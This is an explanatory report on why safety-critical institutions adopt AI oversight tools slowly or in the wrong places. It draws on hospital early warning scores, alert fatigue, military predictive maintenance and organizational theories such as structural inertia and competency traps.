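# Why hospitals, regulators and militaries adopt AI oversight tools slowly or in the wrong places

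## What an AI oversight tool is and what it means to adopt one

An AI oversight tool is software that uses AI to monitor for danger or advise on decisions, or software that monitors an AI system in use. Safety-critical institutions are organizations whose errors can kill or injure people, such as hospitals, safety regulators and armed forces. They have always depended on people to notice danger in time, whether a nurse reading a chart, an inspector working through accident reports or a mechanic checking an engine. Software now does part of this work.

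Institutions have adopted these tools unevenly, and adoption can go wrong in three ways. It can be slow, so that harm a tool could prevent continues for years after the tool goes on sale. It can be misplaced, when an institution puts the tool where it is easy to buy, install or measure, but the larger risk is elsewhere. It can also be nominal, when the check exists on paper but rarely changes what happens. Waiting is sometimes wise, because some tools do not yet work. Judging a particular case requires knowing what the tool monitors and how much it has become part of daily work.

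### What the tools watch

Many oversight tools monitor patients, equipment, operators or regulated firms. The standard hospital example is the early warning score, a program that uses a patient's vital signs, and sometimes laboratory results, to estimate the risk that the patient will soon die or need intensive care. The simplest scores add up points, while newer ones use machine learning.

Among regulators, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to review airports with heavy helicopter traffic after a midair collision near Washington in January 2025. The FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025) describes machine learning that scans incident reports for themes and areas of risk. In the armed forces, predictive maintenance uses sensor data to forecast when a part will fail so that a crew can replace it first. In *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Congress's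 Government Accountability Office, Army and Navy officials cited cases where such forecasts may have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets.

Other tools monitor an AI system, because a model that worked when it was bought can get worse even if nobody changes it. Patients, equipment or surroundings may change until the incoming data no longer resemble the data the model learned from. This is called drift. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings called AI maintenance a major risk that people often overlook. Her example was the self-driving car company Cruise, which expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses.

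*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital case that includes both tools that help with clinical work and tools that oversee it. One program reads head CT scans for acute bleeding and gives each scan a probability, which a radiologist uses to make a diagnosis. Other software logs diagnoses for audit and flags possible mistakes, while a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for drift. An early warning score belongs in both categories, since it monitors patients and needs monitoring itself.

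*Fiddler Labs*, a catalogue entry from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, describes the military counterpart: software that monitors deployed models and detects drift in the data they receive. Detecting drift helps only if someone can then repair the model, and repairs have been slow. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports a $99.7 million contract meant to let mine-hunting drones learn about unfamiliar mines in days instead of months.

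Regulators mostly watch AI through error reports. In 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, issued an order requiring companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays in charge. This oversight tool is more a legal duty with a database than a piece of software, and it depends on what companies know and report. NHTSA warns that some of its charts show more crashes than took place, because several companies can report the same one. Companies can also learn of crashes late. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cite a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and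 of the other when investigators called a month later. Its vehicles sent data back to the company, but that channel wasn't designed to report crashes.

Medicine has a similar gap. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after release. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides this surveillance between the developer, who tracks drift and stability, and the hospital, which tracks whether the tool is safe in the hospital's workflow. It adds that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough alone.

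### Five stages of adoption

"Adopted" can describe anything from a signed contract to a measured fall in deaths. It helps to split the word into five stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | The institution has paid for, licensed or built the tool | A contract or a budget line |
| Switched on | The tool runs on live cases | Output in the institution's systems |
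| Seen | The output reaches someone who could act on it | A log of opened alerts |
| Acted on | Someone does something they would otherwise have done later or not at all | Bedside visits, repairs or inspections that follow alerts |
| Checked for effect | The institution compares harm with and without the tool | Deaths, breakdowns or crashes against a baseline |

The last row gives the purpose of adopting an oversight tool. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight of AI by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and the same standard suits a tool that monitors patients or engines.

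Duke University Health System in North Carolina went through all five stages without clear evidence that patients did better. In 2015 it added the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which scores patients on seven vital-sign measurements, to its electronic health record. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* compared 42,402 patients treated before the change with 42,920 treated after it, at an academic hospital and a community hospital. The software fired 175,357 alerts. The rate of death or transfer to intensive care was 0.94 times the earlier rate at the academic hospital and 0.90 times at the community hospital. Both margins of error include no change, but also a modest benefit. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontline nurses had ignored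 the alert 86% of the time.

A survey would have recorded Duke's use of NEWS as a success. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The survey asked hospitals whether they used any machine learning or other predictive model that displays output or recommendations in their electronic health record, which only establishes that a model is switched on. NEWS does not use machine learning, but the question also covers simpler predictive models, so Duke could have answered yes throughout the period when its nurses passed over most of the alerts and its patients fared no measurably better. The person who answers is typically the chief information officer, who knows which tools are running but is seldom at the bedside.

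In the same survey, 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch, 58% did it for all or most of their models, and 18% did not know. That is probably more monitoring than the 9% figure for manufacturers' plans would suggest. But a hospital could truthfully report monitoring if it plotted a model's accuracy every quarter and never checked whether fewer patients died.

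Predictive maintenance in the US armed forces stalled between the same stages. In 2007 the Pentagon told the services to start using it where it was feasible and worthwhile. Fifteen years later GAO found that some weapon systems had pilot programs, but that crews did not regularly replace parts based on the forecasts and the services generally lacked measures of the results. GAO made 16 recommendations. By January 2026 the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force had each put an office in charge of predictive maintenance, which closed four of the recommendations. Six of the eight recommendations on measuring and monitoring results were still open.

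The FAA's helicopter review got further in a few weeks, because the agency acted and then checked a measure related to harm. CNN (2025) quotes the agency as saying that it took closer control of helicopters around Las Vegas and gave pilots more traffic advisories, after which reports from collision-avoidance systems fell by 30% in three weeks. A three-week drop at one location is weak evidence that the measures worked, and it cannot show how much the machine learning added to what controllers already knew about the city's many sightseeing flights.

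### One ward in numbers

Suppose a hospital ward treats 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. An early warning tool raises an alert for some of the patients. Three quantities describe how well the tool performs.

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the tool raises an alert. At 80% sensitivity, it catches 16 of the 20 and misses four. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it raises no alert. At 90% specificity, it raises false alerts for 98 of the 980.

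| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will deteriorate | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Will not deteriorate | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 16 ÷ (16 + 98), or about 14%. A nurse who answers every alert will find that about six in seven are for patients in no danger.

This surprises people who hear "80% sensitivity and 90% specificity" and picture a tool that is usually right. It happens because deterioration is rare. On a sicker ward, where 100 of the 1,000 patients will deteriorate, the same tool raises 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts are right. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% on the original ward halves the false alerts to 49 and lifts the positive predictive value to about 25%, which still leaves about three false alerts for every true one.

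Real tools perform in this range. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, tested six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. At a moderate alert threshold, between 6.3% and 17.3% of the readings that triggered an alert, depending on the score, were followed within 24 hours by a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care. eCART, a machine learning model, performed best. The Epic Deterioration Index, also an AI model and the most widely available of such scores, performed worst, behind even NEWS, a simple points score. All six had a higher specificity than the imaginary ward's 90%, but most of their alerts were still wrong because, at the study's rates, only about one reading in a hundred preceded a deterioration.

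A tool's measured accuracy depends on whether results are counted by patient stay or by individual reading. A real tool recalculates its score many times during a stay, which gives it many chances to catch a deteriorating patient but also to raise a false alarm. Counted by stay, NEWS at the moderate threshold flagged 84% of the patients who deteriorated. It also flagged almost a third of all stays, and about 12% of those ended in deterioration, which is close to the figure in the worked ward example. Counted by reading, its sensitivity was only 52%. *P-WIN deployment*, on a warning system for children's intensive care, favors also reporting predictive value per alert, since staff see alerts one at a time.

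Other sources suggest that 80% sensitivity is generous. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports a positive predictive value of 14.2% at the high-risk threshold, almost the same as the ward's, but a sensitivity of 38.6%. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, the scores hospitals commonly use often detect fewer than a quarter of events, although results vary widely between institutions.

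### Alert fatigue and the response of staff

An alert helps a patient only if someone responds, and people who receive many wrong alerts learn to stop responding. Alert fatigue is the loss of sensitivity that comes from receiving too many warnings, which leads busy staff to ignore them or fail to respond properly. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), cites a 2014 study of 66 intensive care beds where monitors produced more than two million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day. Most alerts from health care technology are clinically unimportant, and clinicians are right to ignore those, but AHRQ explains that they may then ignore critical alerts too.

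Duke's nurses had reason for their habit. Only 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital, and 7.4% at the community hospital, came within 12 hours of the event they were meant to predict. In earlier research that Sperber and colleagues cite, clinicians ignored or overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

In the worked ward example, the tool raises true alerts for 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients. If nurses answer 14% of alerts, as at Duke, and cannot tell true alerts from false ones, about two of those patients get a response. A better model with 90% sensitivity would raise 18 true alerts, and about two and a half patients would get a response. If the hospital instead kept the old model and persuaded nurses to answer half of the alerts, eight would. The real gap is probably smaller, because experienced nurses can do better than chance at telling which alerts matter. Improving the model can also raise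 the response rate, since fewer false alerts give staff more reason to answer. Still, a hospital that spends its whole budget on accuracy may be neglecting its larger problem, which is that nurses leave most alerts unanswered.

Duke's main hospital replaced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) with a machine learning score trained on the hospital's own patients. NEWS had sent alerts around the clock, but the new score appears at shift changes. It goes mainly to the charge nurses who run the ward, and they see red, yellow or green instead of a number.

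At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, remote nurses reviewed the alerts from a warning score, and ward staff did not see them directly. An analysis of its hospitals, which Sperber and colleagues cite, found a 16% lower risk of death where the score was in use. Added staff and reorganized teams may account for part of the difference.

A trial at Inha University Hospital in South Korea tried to isolate the effect of staff responding to an AI alert. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 2,906 ward admissions that set off the same alert. Staff reassessed or treated 48% of these patients within 24 hours. Of that group, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward and 1.70% died in hospital, compared with 2.07% and 2.74% of the others.

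The difference is large, but nobody assigned patients to the groups at random, and some of the investigators work for the company that makes the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, explains the problem with such comparisons when discussing a study of sepsis alerts. Staff respond more readily when patients look ill and when shifts have enough people, and both affect survival whatever the software does. In the Korean trial, the patients who got a response had higher risk scores when the alert fired, which would tend to hide a benefit, while any better staffing on their shifts would exaggerate it.

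There is little evidence on whether electronic early warning systems reduce deaths. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, a review, counted 70 outcomes reported in studies of these systems. Fourteen were earlier warning and six were reduced mortality.

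## Organizational routines and why reliable institutions change them slowly

When an early warning alert fires, a nurse has to leave one task and start another. Nurses have already learned from colleagues who takes vital signs and when, who calls the doctor, and how worried to be before calling. Organizational researchers call these patterns of work routines. A hospital can switch on new software in a day, but patients benefit only if the routines around it change too, and that usually takes much longer.

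### What a routine is

A routine is a repeated way of doing things, formal or informal, that outlasts the people who carry it out. The research review *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) counts as routines the rules, forms, conventions and technologies an organization operates by, along with the shared beliefs that support them. A hospital's routines can include both a written sepsis protocol and an unwritten understanding that nobody wakes the surgeon at 3 a.m. for a mild fever.

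People follow a routine by matching a procedure to a situation. A nurse who finds a patient's blood pressure low recognizes the situation and does what the ward does in such cases, without calculating the expected benefit of every possible response. This is quick, and colleagues can predict what the nurse will do. It also means a new tool changes little until the ward has settled which procedure to follow in response to its output.

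Routines preserve lessons from past events even after staff forget the events. Suppose that after a fatal overdose, a hospital began requiring two nurses to check each dose of a certain drug. Twenty years later the nurses still check in pairs, but few of them know what happened or whether a newer pump has removed the danger. A manager who wants software to replace the second nurse can't easily tell whether the rule is obsolete or still guards against a danger that nobody on the ward has seen. Hospitals are slow to adopt such tools partly because they are reasonably cautious about changing rules like this.

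Routines survive staff turnover because newcomers learn them through training, written rules and imitation. Levitt and March give the example of police recruits, most of whom come to act as officers are expected to, even if they joined with quite different ideas. This learning can fail when many newcomers arrive at once, or when they belong to a profession with strong norms of its own, as doctors and nurses do.

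Organizations also learn from results, using a routine more after it succeeds and less after it fails. This works poorly when things nearly always go well whatever people do, because people become committed to whichever routine they started with, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning. At Duke's academic hospital, nearly all of the early warning alerts were false, so a nurse would almost always have seen the patient come to no harm that shift, whether or not the nurse responded to the alert. Learning from success can also lead to a competency trap, in which an organization keeps practicing an inferior procedure and never gets enough experience with a better one to make it worth using.

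### Routines as described and as performed

Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, distinguish a routine's "ostensive" aspect, the general pattern people have in mind, from its "performative" aspect, what particular people do on a particular day. A head nurse asked how the ward handles a deteriorating patient would describe the ostensive aspect. Staff vary what they do to suit the patient, the hour and whoever is on shift, and some variations catch on and change the general pattern. Routines can therefore change without anyone ordering it.

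Hospital staff do not always use early warning scores as intended. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how ward staff detect deterioration, cites a study in which staff miscalculated NEWS for 18.9% of patients and responded inadequately in 25.9% of cases. In a simulation with a similar score, only 11% of trained nurses calculated it correctly. However, trained nurses measured breathing rate about twice as often as untrained ones, and 77% of them assessed the patient immediately, compared with 58% of untrained nurses, though the difference in immediate assessment could be due to chance. Training seems to have helped mainly by directing nurses' attention to the patient, since few of them calculated the score correctly.

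A designer who knew only the routine as described would see the arithmetic as the weak point and automate it. Duke automated it, but the response remained weak. A later paper by Pentland and Feldman, from 2008, is subtitled *On the folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action*. Here the artifact is the alert, and the pattern of action is a nurse going to the bedside, calling a doctor and being taken seriously.

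Automation can also remove useful steps that the description of a routine leaves out. Levitt and March observed that expert systems, the rule-based AI of the 1980s, had trouble reproducing the casual checking and overlapping effort of people who look things up for themselves. A nurse who copies vital signs onto a chart by hand sees the earlier readings and may notice a trend. Automatic entry saves several minutes, but the nurse may no longer look at those readings.

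### The same technology in different hospitals

If a machine's effects depend on how people actually carry out a routine, the same machine could have different effects in two similar hospitals. Barley (1986) reported such a case in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*. He observed the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, before they began using identical CT scanners and for nearly nine months afterwards. He sorted the exchanges between radiologists, who are doctors, and technologists, who run the machines, into recurring types and tracked who made the operational decisions.

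Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell his findings in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*. Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and added two technologists who did not. By the end of the third week, the radiologist and technologists were solving problems together. Then five radiologists without CT experience began rotating through, and the technologists knew more about CT than the doctors they answered to. They taught the doctors discreetly and sometimes interpreted scans for them. The doctors grew anxious and hostile, and blamed the technologists for faults in the equipment. Eventually the doctors withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine scanning decisions alone.

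At Urban, two radiologists knew CT, and all eight technologists came from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, contradicted their own instructions and took over the controls. The technologists could see no method to learn, so they kept asking what to do, and the radiologists concluded that they weren't trying. The radiologists stayed out of the scanning area for about two weeks to encourage independence, but the technologists mainly responded by bringing more questions to their office. The technologists gained some discretion only after the hospital moved out the four technologists the doctors thought least competent and brought in radiologists who were new to CT. These new radiologists asked the technologists for help more readily than the newcomers at Suburban had.

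Black and colleagues built a simulation from this account and concluded that a new technology brings benefits fastest when the occupations that share it have similar levels of expertise. At Urban the imbalance reinforced itself, because technologists who seldom controlled the machine had little chance to learn it. Training only the data team, or only the doctors, to use an AI tool may therefore slow adoption by everyone else.

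Barley's statistical results are less secure than his observations. He reported that control over decisions passed to technologists at different rates in the two departments. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, reanalyzed the data under other statistical assumptions, such as fitting a curve instead of a straight line, and found no difference in the rates or in the number of phases. This weakens the claim that the departments ended up with measurably different structures. It doesn't change what Barley saw people do, though two hospitals are a small sample to generalize from.

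Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001) studied 16 hospitals as each took up minimally invasive heart surgery. According to AcaWiki's *Disrupted Routines*, the surgeon in the conventional operation opens the breastbone, sees the heart throughout and asks for help at fairly predictable moments. In the new operation, the surgeon works through small incisions between the ribs, and a balloon inside the aorta replaces the usual clamp. The surgeon can't see or feel the balloon directly, so other team members have to read monitors and speak up. Their companion paper, *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (2000), identifies the precision of the old routine as a barrier, because the teams had to relearn how to work together.

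According to Psych Safety's *Disrupted Routines*, a summary of the 2001 study, the researchers conducted 165 interviews over five months in 1998. They ranked the hospitals on how well they had put the technology into use, using clinical data from all 669 operations in the first six months. Success was associated with how teams learned, but not with size, resources, academic status, past innovation or support from senior management. In all seven of the most successful hospitals, team members felt safe speaking up during the early operations and the surgeon actively coached the team. Among the seven least successful, team members felt safe speaking up in two and the surgeon actively coached the team in one. The researchers had expected stable team membership to help, but found no sign that it did.

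The study is suggestive at best, because the sample was too small for statistical tests and the researchers described their ideas as speculative. Members of teams that were doing well may also have remembered their surgeon more favorably. All 16 hospitals had top-tier heart surgery departments, so a lack of money or support could still prevent a tool's adoption elsewhere. *Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) cites other research in which management support, spare resources and experience with innovation did help.

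Another paper from the same project found that teams could partly make up for inexperience. INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001) reports the paper's conclusion that an organization with less experience than its rivals can outperform them if it learns more from each case.

Rank can also limit the effect of an early warning alert. The alert often goes to a nurse, who may then have to persuade a doctor to come. If nurses on a ward hesitate to call doctors, a more accurate alert might not change the response.

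### Duke's early warning scores

Under Duke's routine for NEWS, a nurse was supposed to respond when a patient's score crossed a threshold and an alert appeared in the electronic record. In practice, nurses left most of the alerts unanswered, and patients fared no measurably better. In discussion groups that Sperber and colleagues describe, nurses said they did not understand how the score worked or how to use it in care. They also complained that alerts they had not accepted kept firing for the same patient.

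After Duke's evaluation of NEWS at two hospitals appeared in 2019, the academic hospital replaced NEWS with its own score, while the community hospital kept it. The hospitals share a record system but decide separately which tools to run in it. Inertia may not fully explain the community hospital's decision, since NEWS alerts had been right more often there.

In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of an In-Hospital Optimized Early Warning Score* (2020), O'Brien, Goldstein and colleagues describe building the replacement from 87,897 hospital stays between 2014 and 2016, with about 50 pieces of information on each patient. The strongest predictors were still the vital signs in NEWS. NEWS apparently included the right measurements but weighted them wrongly for Duke's patients.

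The team also asked nurses how they wanted to receive the result. The nurses were uncomfortable with percentages, because even a patient at high risk could have a predicted chance below 1% of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. The team used colors instead, setting the red threshold so that about one red patient in ten would deteriorate, and the yellow threshold so that red and yellow together would include 80% of the patients who deteriorated.

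O'Brien and colleagues then ran a ten-week silent trial, in which they used the tool on live cases but hid its output from the people making decisions. The trial covered 4,210 hospital stays, with 130 deaths or transfers to intensive care.

| Result in the silent trial | Replacement score | NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Red flags or alerts that were right | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Deteriorations flagged red (or by a NEWS alert) | 4.9% | 23.9% |
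| Deteriorations flagged red or yellow | 32.9% | No yellow level |

The red flags were as reliable as the designers had hoped, but red and yellow flags together caught 33% of deteriorations instead of the intended 80%. A charge nurse who checked only the red patients would have had fewer false alarms than under NEWS but would have missed 19 of every 20 patients who got worse. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the yellow threshold had to be lowered, which would catch more patients but also cause more false alarms.

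Overall, the new score ranked patients' risk better than NEWS. Given one patient who will deteriorate within 12 hours and one who won't, it scored the first higher 75% of the time, compared with 69% for NEWS and 50% for a coin toss. The researchers warned that better prediction might not improve care, because patients deteriorate for many reasons and it isn't always clear what to do even for a patient known to be at risk.

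The replacement probably fits the ward's routines better. Nurses already hand over patients at shift change, and charge nurses already oversee the whole ward, so they get the score when they can use it. Nurses had complained that they did not understand NEWS, but the replacement is harder to understand in one respect. With NEWS, a nurse can see how many points each vital sign contributed. The new score combines more than 40 inputs, and nobody at the bedside can tell which one turned a patient red.

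No one yet knows whether charge nurses act on the colors more often than staff nurses acted on the alerts, or whether fewer patients die. Sperber and colleagues held three sessions in which staff and developers mapped what helps and hinders use of the two scores, and as of April 2026 they were still analyzing the results. Their project will produce a model of adoption and a record of staff opinions, but it isn't designed to measure deaths. Comparing the two hospitals wouldn't answer either question, because the scores differ in inputs, timing, audience, display and meaning, and the hospitals differ too.

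Staffing changes could also distort a comparison over time. *Two-Year Outcomes of an Electronic Health Record Integrated Rapid Response Team Model* (Tart, Kester and colleagues, 2023) describes an academic medical center in the southeastern United States that created a dedicated team for deteriorating patients. Previously, one nurse, one doctor and one respiratory therapist had left their own patients to answer calls. The new team had four critical care nurses and a hospital doctor, and it also visited patients before anyone called. Emergency calls of the kind used for cardiac arrest fell from 166 in the year before the change to 115 in the second year after it, and unplanned transfers to intensive care fell by 25%. The abstract does not name the hospital, but O'Brien is a co-author. If it was Duke, any improvement in those years could be due to the extra staff rather than the score.

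Duke has since added a machine learning model. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) reports that it went live in May 2025 on the academic hospital's intermediate and stepdown units, where patients need closer watching than on a general ward. The model recalculates risk every 20 minutes and pages the patient response team's charge nurse about nine times a day, waiting at least six hours before paging again about the same patient. Staff at Duke Regional, the community hospital, were comparing the model's logged output with real emergencies before going live, and planned to set thresholds partly by how many pages the nurses could handle. As of April 2026, DIHI had no results on deaths or transfers. Eleven years after Duke switched on NEWS, Duke's evaluations have not yet shown that any of these scores saves lives.

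### Structural inertia

Duke was slow partly because the problem was difficult. Hannan and Freeman (1984), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, offer a more general explanation, which would apply even where a better tool was plainly available. They argue that the stable procedures that make an organization reliable and accountable also make it resist change, which they call structural inertia. Their argument is based on selection, as in biology, where some organizations fail and those that survive share certain traits.

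Hannan and Freeman's first premise is that reliable and accountable organizations are more likely to survive. Reliability means that quality varies little from one occasion to the next, even if the average is unremarkable. Accountability means being able to show how the organization used its resources and which decisions led to a result. Clients, courts and funders will often accept a higher price for both. They expected the demand for accountability to be especially strong where the risk is substantial, and gave medical care as an example.

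The second premise is that reliability and accountability both depend on an organization following its procedures in much the same way from day to day. If each surgical team in a hospital improvised, the hospital could not promise patients a consistent standard of care. It would also struggle to defend itself after a death, because there would be no usual practice to compare the team's actions against.

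The third premise is that reproducible procedures resist change. The training, written rules and settled expectations that keep a procedure the same from one shift to the next also keep it the same when a manager wants to change it. If all three premises hold, the organizations that survive will tend to change slowly, and this can be true even if everyone in them is hardworking and open to new ideas.

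Hannan and Freeman considered an organization inert if it reorganizes more slowly than conditions around it change, so a pace that was adequate for CT scanners may be too slow for software that improves every few months. They also thought that attempts at deep change temporarily make an organization more likely to fail, because it loses the reliability of the old procedures before it has mastered new ones. In a hospital, some of the harm would fall on patients.

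The argument applies most strongly to an organization's core, which includes its goals, lines of authority and main technology, while peripheral features change more easily. This fits the uneven adoption of early warning scores fairly well. An extra alert in the electronic record is peripheral, so a hospital can add it without much resistance. A rule that lets a nurse summon the intensive care team because of a score, over a doctor's objection, changes the lines of authority and is likely to meet more resistance.

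### Selection among public bodies

Many safety-critical institutions are public, and public bodies seldom die. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, traced 175 US federal organizations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found much higher mortality, with 62% of the agencies created after 1946 gone by 1997. But Congress is unlikely to abolish an organization like the Navy for poor maintenance records, so selection can hardly explain inertia in such organizations.

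The objection weakens the first premise, but the rest of the argument can still hold if the pressure comes from elsewhere. Officials can lose their jobs, budgets and court cases even if their agency is safe. An official who approves a new procedure that kills someone will probably face an inquiry, while one who keeps an old procedure that kills people at the usual rate may never be questioned about it. That is enough to make reproducible procedures attractive. Inertia of this kind is also easier to reduce than Hannan and Freeman's version implies. If legislatures and courts create it through what they ask officials to account for, they can reduce it by asking about something else, such as the harm caused by leaving a tool unused.

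### High-reliability organizations

Some organizations run dangerous operations with few accidents and adjust their procedures all the time. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US aircraft carriers. Crews rotate so often that training never stops, and people arriving from other ships bring different methods. Crews argue over procedures and revise them in small ways. When operations speed up, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt operations if they see danger.

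These crews get consistent results even though some of their procedures vary, which is hard to reconcile with the second premise. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) offers a way to revise that premise. It argues that the way people watch for trouble and interpret it has to stay stable, while their actions can vary. Fixed procedures alone cannot make an organization reliable, because they cannot cover situations nobody foresaw. Such an institution might adopt a good warning tool quickly, since everyone's work would already include looking for signs of trouble.

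It is less clear how far the carrier example applies to a hospital ward. Researchers chose these organizations because they had good records, and nobody knows how many others adjusted just as freely and had accidents. Carrier crews also see the result of each landing within seconds, while deterioration on a ward is rare and its causes are often obscure. Levitt and March warn that an organization that changes often can drift at random, because it makes each change before it has seen enough cases to understand the last one. Duke has already lengthened the pause between pages to its response nurses from four hours to six. That seems sensible, but it could take years of data to show whether the longer pause delays help for any patient.

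### Normalization of deviance

Small adjustments can also move an institution steadily toward danger. Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, traced how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a flaw that its engineers had known about for years. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, which were designed on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings. Hot gas damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, ran tests, calculated that the ring would still seal with more damage than they had seen, and formally accepted the risk. They repeated these steps when later flights brought more damage, and accepted that too.

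On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that the weather was too cold for the rings. They could not support this with the kind of data NASA's reviews normally required, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules, but found that people were mostly following them. She described a "normalization of deviance," in which a group gradually comes to treat a former warning as normal because nothing terrible has followed so far. NASA's procedure was reproducible and thoroughly documented, so it met Hannan and Freeman's standards of reliability and accountability fairly well, yet it also allowed the danger to persist from flight to flight. An institution that changes its routines slowly may be protecting people, or it may be preserving a hazard it no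 longer notices.

Like NASA's engineers, Duke's nurses learned from one uneventful case after another that they could disregard a warning. The nurses had better grounds, since nearly all their alerts were false, while the damage to the O-rings was real. But a nurse had no good way to check this during a shift. Duke found out how often the alerts were right only by comparing a year of them with patient outcomes.

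## Competency traps and other reasons a better tool stays unused

A hospital can test a better tool, measure it correctly and still reject it, because its staff have had years of practice with the tool they already use. Levitt and March described this as a competency trap, in which practice with an inferior procedure crowds out practice with a better one. A better tool can also stay unused because of a trial that went badly by chance, overwork or an unwillingness to write off old spending. These causes look much the same to an outsider but need different remedies.

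### How the trap works

An organization learns which procedures to use while also getting better at the ones it already uses. In Levitt and March's software example, an organization comes to prefer some systems over others while its staff become more skilled with the ones they have. A manager comparing two systems sees only results that combine how good each system could be with how much practice the staff have had with it.

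This kind of specialization is usually harmless, because the procedure an organization practices most is often a good one. Levitt and March thought the trap was most likely to do damage where newer procedures are better than older ones, as in a developing technology. A hospital buying AI tools today is in this position, because each improvement arrives after it has mastered the previous version.

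They also describe what makes the trap stronger or weaker. A large gap in potential between the two procedures tends to break it. The trap is also weaker when staff learn the new procedure quickly, since they soon become good enough for its advantage to show. It is stronger when the organization is quick to choose which procedure to keep, because it will often choose before anyone has had enough practice with the new one.

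### A pilot that rejects the better tool

A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Researchers who studied aircraft factories in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labor cost of an airframe fell as the factory built more of them. Levitt and March give the relationship as a learning curve:

cost of the nth use = cost of the first use × n^(−a)

The constant a sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.2, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about 13%. Curves of this shape fit many products reasonably well, although the speed varies widely between industries. In a hospital, such a curve could describe the staff time needed to deal with one alert.

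Suppose a ward's old routine cost 100 the first time staff used it, and a new routine built around a better tool costs 80. For both, a is 0.2.

| Number of uses | Cost of old routine | Cost of new routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | 63 | 50 |
| 50 | 46 | 37 |
| 328 | 31 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 20 |

The new routine always costs 20% less than the old one at the same level of experience. But the ward has already used the old routine 1,000 times, which has brought its cost per use down to about 25. After a pilot of 50 cases, the new routine costs about 37, and the ward concludes that it is nearly 50% more expensive. The ward has measured the cost correctly, but its mistake is to assume that the cost will stay at 37, when another 278 uses would bring it down to 25.

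Even then, the switch would not have paid for itself, because the ward would have borne higher costs for the first 328 uses while the old routine kept getting slightly cheaper. The new routine's total cost falls below the old one's only after about 1,800 uses. A manager who has to meet this year's budget has a good reason to refuse, even if the hospital expects to use the tool for a decade.

Changing the numbers shows how Levitt and March's conditions work. If the new routine's first use cost 50 instead of 80, it would match the old one after about 31 uses, and the 50-case pilot would favor it. If the first use still cost 80 but staff learned faster, with an a of 0.3, the new routine would catch up after 48 uses and the pilot would narrowly favor it. If the ward kept the original numbers but decided after 10 cases, the new routine would look twice as expensive as the old one.

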